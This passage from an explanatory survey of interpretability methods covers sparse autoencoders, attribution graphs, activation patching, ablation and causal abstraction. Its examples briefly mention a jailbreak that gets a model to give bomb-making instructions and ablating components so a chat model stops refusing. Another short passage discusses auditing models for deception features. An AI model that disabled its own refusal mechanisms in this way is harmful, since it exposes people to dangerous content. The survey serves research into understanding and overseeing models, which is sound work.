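On artificial data that consisted of sparse sums of known directions, the design that had been least consistent on Pythia reached an overlap of 99.7% with almost no error. SAEs can therefore be both accurate and consistent when the data have this structure. Nelson and colleagues suspect that their training method, rather than the design, is the main obstacle on real activations. If so, some SAEs disagree because their training runs stopped at different imperfect solutions. Better training would reduce that disagreement, but it would not help where two lists are equally good.

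### Attribution graphs describe a substitute

A list of features is still not a mechanism, because it leaves out how one feature leads to another. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, try to supply these links for one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used them to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and how it writes rhymes. Researchers build a graph in five steps:

1. They train a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE. Where an SAE reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a sparse list of features. In Anthropic's version, a feature that reads from one layer can add to the output of that layer and all later ones.
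2. They replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and keep its attention heads. The result is a more readable substitute for the model.
3. For the prompt under study, they copy the attention patterns, which record how much each head attends to each position, from the original model's run. They also add a correction wherever the transcoder's output was wrong. On this prompt, the substitute now produces exactly the original's output.
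4. They calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later feature. Because the attention patterns are now fixed, this is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. A feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the next feature's input.
5. They discard the weakest links, group similar features together and label the groups.

In Sawant and Krejčí's example, a feature for Michael Jordan and a feature for sport together activate a feature for discussing basketball. A graph with those links would explain why the model wrote about basketball, provided that the original model computes the same thing.

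The substitute matches the model's output perfectly on the prompt because the corrections guarantee it, so the match is no evidence that the substitute's parts are the model's own. Anthropic found that without the corrections, a substitute for a small 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original only about half the time. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that a head carried information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the source word.

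The researchers therefore test graphs by intervening on the original model. In the best-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the graph showed features for "habit" as well as "rabbit", and linked them to the final word of the second line and to some of the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point in the original model, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they also added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green".

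These results are good evidence that the original model's state at the line break affects which word will end the line several words later, and that the model fits the rest of the line to that word. They are much weaker evidence that the named features are the model's own parts. Another transcoder might have divided the "rabbit" feature in two, or mixed it with features for other animals, and suppressing those pieces together could have had the same effect. The researchers also often had to push features well beyond their normal activity to get a clear result, which suggests that the features captured only part of what the model was using.

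A graph contains many more links than anyone tests, and the links inside the substitute might be wrong even when its outputs are right. Training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLPs' outputs, whether or not it computes them in the same way. Different computations can produce the same outputs, as the Clock and the Pizza do.

### Parts for a purpose

One reply is that researchers don't need a single correct list of a model's parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than the features the model "truly" uses. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where scientists choose the level of detail that suits their question.

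This allows researchers to use one broad base64 feature in one study and three narrow ones in another without deciding which is real. But they have to give up on listing everything in a model, which some researchers had hoped would let them check that the model will never lie. If the list depends on the SAE's size and random seed, not finding a deception feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has none.

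The comparison with biology also has a limit. A description of a neuron's ion channels is compatible with a description of the whole cell because the channels are parts of the cell. But two SAEs of the same size can divide the same activations into features that only partly overlap, and in that case a researcher's purpose does not explain why the two divisions differ.

### Conditions under which there is a right answer

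Peng and colleagues defend the more ambitious view that models are built from "atomic" features. They prove that if features are sparse and varied enough, and have distinct enough directions, the correct list of features is the only efficient one. No other exact list can use fewer features per text, and a shorter list would need at least twice as many features for some texts.

A list of nine combinations can describe each picture with one feature instead of two, but only if every blue square is equally blue and square. If a picture could be very blue and only slightly square, say (1, 0.2), the combined direction could not reproduce it. The theorem assumes that amounts vary in this way, so the blue square example does not contradict it. The remaining question is whether amounts vary this way in a real model.

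The theory also predicts that small SAEs find the most common atomic features and that larger ones keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched between SAEs trained on different collections of text. In one case of splitting, a feature for texts beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew but recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs more active features, so some splitting may come from setting the limit on active features too low.

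These are the best results so far for the view that there is a right list to find, but they concern only two models, neither of which generates text. Nearly a third of the features in the smaller SAEs did not persist, and the theorem assumes, without proving, that atomic features exist. Other proofs rely on similar conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires each example to contain only a few features and the features' directions to be nearly at right angles, and warns that isolating individual features may be impossible without these conditions.

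Researchers can also collect data that make the features easier to identify. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that uses pairs of examples in which some concepts differ, such as two versions of a review that differ in sentiment. Under its assumptions, the method can identify the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Suitable pairs also take work to write, and researchers must decide in advance which distinctions to look for.

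### Models built with named parts

The remaining option is to give the model its parts during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from the company Guide Labs. They used language models to tag passages from 6.6 million documents, then merged the tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts, each with a label and a description. Another model used this library to annotate over a trillion tokens of training text. Steerling-8B learned to predict text and to activate the right concepts for it.

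Just before the output, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. The last step is linear, so the score for any token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "can't" gets a score of 5.0, made up of 3.2 from a concept for dangerous requests, 1.1 from one for apologies and 0.7 from the remainder. Removing the first concept at this point would lower the score by exactly 3.2. Nobody has to train a substitute network to find this out, and the list of concepts stays the same from one training run to the next.

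Guide Labs reports that the concept module takes up 4% of the model's weights. On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark scores were within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how the method would affect the size or performance of a much larger model. The method also requires annotation that ordinary training does not need.

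Steerling-8B comes closer to Rudin's remedy than explaining a finished model does, but only its last step is readable. Most of the computation happens in ordinary transformer layers, which Madsen and colleagues do not claim people can understand. The sum could show that the concept for dangerous requests made the model refuse, but not how the earlier layers classified the request as dangerous.

The names can be wrong too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing this concept would change the output by exactly the predicted amount, even though its label is misleading. They train the model to keep concepts close to their labels and the remainder small, but information that fits none of the 33,000 concepts can still end up in the remainder, where it has no name, or in a concept whose name does not describe it.

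## What does it show when changing a component changes the output?

Researchers usually study what a component does by changing it and watching the output. If ablating an attention head makes a chat model answer requests it used to refuse, the head has something to do with refusal. Its exact role is harder to determine, because very different arrangements of parts can produce the same result.

### Three levels of causal question

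The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three ascending levels. Questions of *association* ask whether two things go together. Questions of *intervention* ask what happens to one thing when somebody changes the other. *Counterfactual* questions ask how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself answer questions on a higher one.

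Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusals. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations $h$ provides evidence of association. It shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer, not that the layer represents or computes it.

To describe interventions, Pearl introduced the notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$. If $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde h$ is the activation that researchers put in place of the layer's own, an effect on refusals means that

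$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y).$$

Observing that $h$ has a certain value gives evidence about what produced that value, but this evidence is lost when researchers set the value themselves. If setting $h$ changes refusal, they have shown that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

Suppose a jailbreak has got a model to explain how to build a bomb. A counterfactual question is which change to the model's activations would have made it refuse that prompt. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires more evidence.

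### Estimands and identifiability

The ladder shows what kind of evidence a question needs, but even the right kind of evidence may be consistent with several answers. Joshi and colleagues use three terms from statistics to describe this problem. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer the question. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. The estimand is *identifiable* if every hypothesis consistent with the evidence gives it the same value.

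What researchers can identify therefore depends on what they can do to the system. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, but researchers can tell them apart with a magnet.

The same is true of circuits, as in the small network where A and B each copy the input. If the estimand is the output when B is set to zero, a researcher can measure it directly. If the estimand is the set of components that carry the input to the output, the researcher can identify it by intervening on A and B separately, but not by checking the outputs of each proposed circuit, because "A", "B" and "A and B" all pass that check.

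*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class in such cases ("either pathway suffices") instead of only the member the search happened to find. It also proves that, as long as some candidate gets every experiment exactly right, further experiments can shrink the class but not enlarge it.

### Two circuits with opposite results

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions for patching activations, called noising and denoising. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns.

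Suppose that A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one, and that a third component, C, combines them to produce the output:

| How C combines A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| OR: C is 1 if either is 1 | (0, 1) gives 1, so nothing breaks | (1, 0) gives 1, so the output returns |
| AND: C is 1 only if both are 1 | (0, 1) gives 0, so the output breaks | (1, 0) gives 0, so nothing returns |

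By symmetry, B gives the same results. Someone who only tried noising would conclude that neither component matters in the OR circuit, and someone who only tried denoising would conclude the same about the AND circuit.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. A passes only the denoising test in the OR circuit and only the noising test in the AND circuit. A component that passes both tests still might not be the only mechanism. If A sends its value to D, and D alone determines the output, then each would pass both tests, and calling either one "the mechanism" would leave out the other.

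Denoising can also make a late component look more self-sufficient than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, although noising shows that the head and both words are necessary too. The neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so patching it in also restores the effect of that earlier step. Similarly, researchers who restore refusals by patching a late layer learn little about how the model recognised the request as one to refuse.

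These asymmetries affect automated searches for circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that tests components one at a time and leaves each one it discards in its patched state. On the AND circuit, a denoising search first restores A and discards it because the output doesn't change. It then restores B, and the output returns because A is still restored, so the search reports only B. If it had started with B, it would have reported only A. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining noising and denoising to recover both kinds of circuit in full.

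The choice of prompts also matters, because patching can only find components that respond differently to the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any component that recognises political leaders in general or that makes the answer a country. Similarly, a researcher who contrasts a request for bomb-making instructions with one for a cake recipe will miss components that recognise requests for instructions, even if refusals depend on those components.

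### How GPT-2 finds the indirect object

One of the most studied circuits is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. For example, name-mover heads supply the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's name, "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the model's accuracy on the task at 79.7%.

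Wang and colleagues judged their explanation by three criteria:

- *Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model.
- *Completeness* asks whether the circuit leaves out anything that matters. Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage to both.
- *Minimality* asks whether the circuit contains anything it does not need.

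In the OR circuit, where either A or B is enough to produce the correct answer, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If a researcher removes A from both this circuit and the whole network, the network still answers correctly through B, but the circuit has no components left. The completeness test therefore shows that B is missing. Minimality is harder to test, because removing either A or B alone from a circuit that contains both doesn't change the output. Researchers who remove only one component at a time could wrongly conclude that both are unnecessary, so they have to remove components in combination to see that each can affect the output.

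Wang and colleagues found that the three criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. Their circuit was among those that failed all of Shi and colleagues' stricter tests.

### Why circuit scores vary

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers have to switch off the rest of the model by ablation or patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers patching, partly because replacing activations with zeros or averages can put the model in states that no real input would produce.

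The choice of replacement value can decide whether a component seems to matter at all. For example, an attention head might add 5 to some number in the residual stream on every prompt, and later layers might only work if the 5 is there. Setting the head's output to zero would break the model, but replacing it with its average or its value from another prompt would change nothing, because both are also 5. The head is necessary for the model to work but carries no information about whether John or Mary gets the drink. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on which of these facts the researcher wants to explain.

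*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks an ablation method down into six choices:

- how finely to divide the model into components;
- whether to edit whole components or the connections between them;
- what value to put in;
- at which positions in the text to do it;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it.

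No two of the earlier studies it compares made all of these choices the same way, so their scores are hard to compare.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers word the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used one search method to find circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 from differently worded prompts, such as sentences with two people or three. It then tested the circuits on other wordings, and their scores ranged from −0.85 to 0.42. A circuit found with one set of sentences may therefore not explain how the model handles the task in general.

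Researchers must also choose how to measure a patch's success. Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer the difference between the scores of two answers, such as "Mary" and "John", before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Adding 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. But the score difference can also mislead. If the model strongly favours "John" on the corrupted prompt, any patch that damages the model indiscriminately will weaken that preference and seem to help "Mary".

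A circuit can even score highly with parts missing, because some heads consistently make the right answer less likely. Suppose the helpful heads add 4 to Mary's lead over John and the unhelpful ones subtract 2, leaving a lead of 2. A circuit with only half of the helpful contribution and none of the unhelpful heads would also produce a lead of 2, so it would score 100% while leaving out much of what the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

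### When another component takes over

The redundancy in the OR circuit also occurs in real models, sometimes in a form that only appears after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, encourages backups like this, but the effect also occurred in models trained without it.

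The circuit for indirect objects also has backups. When researchers ablate a name-mover head, a backup head starts doing its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from McGrath and colleagues' work that compensation makes up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 3.0 to Mary's lead over John would reduce the lead by only 0.9. Heimersheim and Nanda think an effect of this size is usually still visible, but ranking heads by the damage their removal causes would put this one far too low.

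An ablation measures how well the model performs without a component, which can differ from what the component does when it is there. If a hospital has a backup generator, cutting the mains leaves the lights on, even though the mains had been powering them. Researchers can partly get round this problem in a transformer. Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so they can estimate the head's direct contribution to the final scores while the model is intact and compare this with the effect of removing the head. A large difference suggests that something else compensated.

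McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of whichever token the model currently scores highest. If these layers reduce it less when an ablation has already lowered that score, they would hide part of the ablation's effect without being a backup for the missing component in any useful sense.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Even when no other component compensates, the result of an ablation is easy to misread. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on a computer chip, whose workings engineers understand. Neuroscientists often study what a brain region does by observing what happens when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording similarly removed the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of several video games.

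Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Others stopped only one game when removed. These transistors belong to simple devices such as full adders, which add binary digits, and aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor" or a "Space Invaders transistor".

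Donkey Kong does not start without certain transistors, but this does not show that their function is specific to Donkey Kong. Similarly, if removing a head stops a model from refusing but leaves its arithmetic and translation intact, the head might still do something quite general that those other tasks do not need. Testing more tasks would make the label "refusal head" less likely to be wrong, just as trying more games would have shown that other games need some of the Donkey Kong transistors too. But it would not reveal what the head computes. The 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect are not necessarily idle either, since removing transistors one at a time cannot detect those that have a substitute.

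### How often do claims go beyond the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often published claims sound stronger than their evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's ladder. They counted activation patching as intervention. Phrases such as "encodes" and "the circuit" counted as counterfactual, because a reader could take them to mean that the mechanism is necessary or unique.

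Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method allowed (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, but 12.4% of the 185 were two levels too high, as when a paper reports a probing result as what a model "encodes". Overstatement was as common in the body of papers as in their abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

The exact percentage deserves little weight. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main labelling under human supervision, and the researchers checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers. When the same model labelled the claims again with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. Treating some conventional phrases as harmless reduced the original figure to 47.0%. Seven language models labelled every claim. Their agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement,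 which fell below the target of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance.

The labels also depend on what words mean, and Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim in their audit instructions but as a claim of association in the checklist they offer other researchers. A hedged phrase such as "may encode" counted as strongly as "encodes". They say the result measures how readers could misunderstand claims, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

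Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions under which their experiments would support their causal claims. None of the ten hand-picked papers had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. Lin and Liu object that "validation is not identification", because even when a circuit scores well, a different circuit might score equally well.

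Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers used a score in place of an argument, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The evidence that full papers lack such sections therefore comes from the original ten papers, which one person coded and which Lin and Liu do not claim are representative.

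Their proposed remedy follows a convention in economics, where researchers who claim that one thing caused another must say what makes the conclusion valid. They ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what would count against it.
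5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu think Wang and colleagues should have stated three assumptions about the GPT-2 circuit: that it includes every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Their complaint that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the worry about parallel pathways seems too harsh, because Wang and colleagues reported the backup heads themselves. But the case shows how the norm of stating assumptions could help. The backup heads contradict the second assumption, so a reader who saw it listed would know at once which scores to distrust.

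### Can researchers simply compute the counterfactuals?

Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. *Abduction* infers the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened, *action* changes the variable in question, and *prediction* works out the result with those circumstances held fixed. For example, to say whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it, a doctor must infer unrecorded facts about the patient's health. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary activation patching performs only the action step.

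With a neural network, unlike a patient, researchers don't have to infer any hidden circumstances. They can calculate every activation from the weights and the prompt, and if the software picks tokens at random, they can record the random numbers and reuse them. To find out how a model would have completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" if its fifth layer had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in", they can insert that activation and run the remaining layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats a network and its inputs as a complete causal model, with the activations as its variables.

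The objection holds for raw activations, because patching a particular run with everything else held fixed gives the exact counterfactual for that run. Some claims that Joshi and colleagues audited may therefore have better support than their labels suggest. The audit's instructions count "necessary" as an overstatement when the evidence comes from ablation, but ablating a head on a given prompt shows whether the head was necessary for that output, at least relative to the value that replaced it. Joshi and colleagues say that future research should establish when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

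People usually want to know something like whether the model would still have refused if it had not considered the request dangerous. They rarely ask about raw activations. To compute the answer, researchers first have to decide which activations would count as not considering the request dangerous, because the weights are not labelled with what they represent.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and the model refuses when they add up to more than 2. Dangerous requests produce (3, 1) and harmless ones produce (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) separates them perfectly, with readings of 3 and 0. So does the direction (0.8, −0.6), with readings of 1.8 and −0.6. A researcher could call either one the "danger" direction. Removing the first from a dangerous request leaves (0, 1), which adds up to 1, so the model answers. Removing the second leaves (1.56, 2.08), which adds up to 3.64, so the model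 still refuses. Both calculations are exact, but they lead to opposite conclusions about what the model would have done if it had not detected the danger.

The researcher could choose the direction whose removal changes the answer, but this would assume that the model refuses because it detects danger, which is what the experiment was supposed to test. The label also depends on the examples used to find the direction, and even well-chosen examples can rule out only the alternatives someone thought to test.

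## How is the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm tested?

Researchers can avoid some of the circularity in a label such as "danger" by first writing down a complete algorithm and deriving from it what each edit to the network should do. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out a mathematical theory of such tests, and they hope it will keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks.

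### Swapping one intermediate result

Their main example is a task that asks whether (a = b) is the same as (c = d). The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues use shapes, but numbers work equally well. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Work out L, which is True if a = b.
2. Work out R, which is True if c = d.
3. Answer True if L and R are the same.

Now take a base input and a source input, and put the source's value of L into the base run:

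| Run | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 2, 3 | True | False | False |
| Source: 4, 5, 6, 6 | False | True | False |
| Base with L from the source | False | False | True |

Researchers test whether a network does the same by patching the activations that supposedly hold L from the source run into the base run. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If the network runs the algorithm, it should now answer True, even though it answers False when run normally on either input.

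Comparing ordinary outputs would not test this, because a network that had already computed its final answer by the layer in question would also get both inputs right. That network's activations at the layer would hold "False" in both runs, so swapping them would leave the answer at False. The answer can change to True only if the network keeps the result for the left pair separate from the result for the right pair and combines them afterwards.

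A single swap can still mislead. Suppose the patched activations hold the number a instead of L. The swap then has the same effect as changing the base input to 4, 1, 2, 3, where neither pair matches, so the network outputs True, just as it would if the activations held L. Using 4, 4, 6, 7 as the source separates the two possibilities. L is True in both the base and source runs, so if the activations hold L, the output stays False. If they hold a, the network again works with 4, 1, 2, 3 and outputs True.

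Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to run the three-step algorithm on three shapes. Four neurons in its first hidden layer compare the left pair and another four compare the right pair. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate result, and 531,441 ways to replace both results using a separate source for each. The network and the algorithm agree in every case.

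### Causal abstraction and its score

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Let $i$ be an edit to the network, $\omega(i)$ the corresponding edit to the algorithm, and $\tau$ a function that translates the network's state into the algorithm's. The requirement is that

$$\tau(\text{network's state after } i) = \text{algorithm's state after } \omega(i).$$

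Geiger and colleagues show that any such translation combines three kinds of simplification. It can ignore some neurons, group several neurons into one variable, and treat different patterns of activity as the same value. In the hand-built network, the translation groups four neurons into L and assigns the value False to all the patterns that unequal shapes produce.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

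$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{swaps tried}}.$$

If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. If they differ, the IIA has to be compared with the score an empty hypothesis would get. Suppose each pair of numbers matches half the time. The source's L then equals the base's L in half of the swaps, so the answer shouldn't change in those cases. A perfect network would therefore have an IIA of 50% even if the patched activations had no effect.

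### Finding a variable spread over several neurons

In a trained network, L may not have neurons of its own. Suppose that True counts as 1 and False as 0, and that two neurons hold

$$n_1 = L - R, \qquad n_2 = L + R.$$

The base input (L = 1, R = 0) gives the activations (1, 1), and the source input (L = 0, R = 1) gives (−1, 1). Replacing $n_1$ turns the base state into the source state, so the answer stays False. Replacing $n_2$ changes nothing. Someone who patched one neuron at a time would conclude that the network does not compute L.

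Turning the axes by 45 degrees solves the problem, because

$$\frac{n_1 + n_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,L, \qquad \frac{n_2 - n_1}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,R.$$

A researcher can now take the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. Turning the axes back gives the activations (0, 0), which mean that neither pair matches, and the network answers True.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many coordinates, $k$, should hold the variable. For a rotation $Q$, the patched activation is

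$$h' = Q^{-1}\big(\text{first } k \text{ coordinates of } Qh_{\text{source}},\ \text{the rest of } Qh_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The software runs the remaining layers on $h'$, compares the result with the algorithm's answer, and adjusts $Q$ to make that answer more likely. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs while the network's weights stay fixed. The researchers then measure IIA on pairs they did not use for training. Geiger and colleagues report that reading the weights of a network trained on the equality task reveals nothing about whether it runs the three-step algorithm, but DAS finds a rotation under which the network does.

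DAS rewards any rotation that produces the predicted answers, so it might find one that works through a route the network does not normally use.

### Swaps that should change nothing

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in ways that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, researchers state which part of the network corresponds to each step of the algorithm, then make these replacements throughout the network. The part that supposedly holds L gets its activation from a random input with the same value of L. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get theirs from any random input.

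For the base input 1, 1, 2, 3, the value of L might come from a run on 7, 7, 5, 5, and that of R from a run on 8, 6, 4, 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer False. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose workings they knew. They found that it could identify the true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but that it also had limitations.

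Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions sometimes give different results. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) compared them with a third method in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* and found that each of the three accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

One reason is that causal scrubbing never compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. Suppose a proposed algorithm gets the last step backwards and answers True when L and R differ. The swaps depend only on which inputs share a value, so scrubbing makes the same swaps as before and the hypothesis passes. But the algorithm's IIA on a perfect network would be zero, because the algorithm always predicts the wrong answer.

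In other cases causal scrubbing is stricter. Suppose a researcher correctly identifies the neurons that hold L but doesn't mention the ones that hold R. An interchange intervention leaves the R neurons as they were in the base run, so the network gives every predicted answer. Causal scrubbing fills them with values from random inputs, and the network fails. That failure is evidence against the claim that the researcher has described the whole mechanism, but not against the narrower claim that the identified neurons hold L.

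### A map that fits any algorithm to any network

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible function to convert activations into new coordinates. They call this function an *alignment map*. They proved that some alignment map will then make any algorithm for a task pass every interchange intervention on any network, as long as five conditions hold:

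- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as they do for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the theorem holds because the map can compute the algorithm itself. Each input produces different activations, so a powerful enough map can identify the base input as 1, 1, 2, 3 and the source input as 4, 5, 6, 6. It can then compute L for each and store it in a separate coordinate, even if the network never computes L. After the swap, the map has to turn the mixed coordinates back into activations, and it can turn them into activations that make the network answer True. The network only has to keep different inputs distinguishable and be able to produce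 either answer.

Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable. They prove that the one about fingerprints almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. To test whether such a map can be learned from data, Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds. The simplest left the neurons as they were, the next were linear maps of the kind DAS uses, and the most powerful were reversible neural networks.

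On the equality task, linear maps gave much lower IIA in a small trained network's third layer than in its earlier layers, but non-linear maps gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might therefore conclude that the network no longer held L and R separately by the third layer. The near-perfect IIA doesn't show that the third layer still uses L, however, because a powerful map could recalculate L from the activations there if they still identify the input.

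The maps could also fit algorithms to untrained networks. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. For the indirect-object task, the algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second in the sentence. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA with this algorithm on Pythia language models with random weights. They could also fit it to trained Pythia models that were too small to learn the task.

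These results go beyond the theorem, because it assumes that the network solves the task and a random network does not. But the results fall short of the theorem for another algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested on the equality task, which copies a and works out everything else in one later step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. They blame the limited capacity of their maps, since the activations do seem to identify a, but they did not show that a larger map would succeed.

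The results over the course of training are more encouraging. Pythia-410M began to learn the indirect-object task at around step 3,000. An alignment map with eight layers had an almost perfect IIA from the start, so its score could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

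Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If they allow only linear maps, they assume something about how networks store information, which is one of the things they want to find out. If they allow any map, every algorithm passes the test. Geiger and colleagues resist the first option because they think a general theory should not rule out non-linear features in advance.

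### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Incompatible algorithms can also pass the same tests for reasons other than non-linear maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their first example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

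There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These give the same outputs but have different intermediate results, so a mechanistic explanation should specify which one the network uses and which neurons carry it out.

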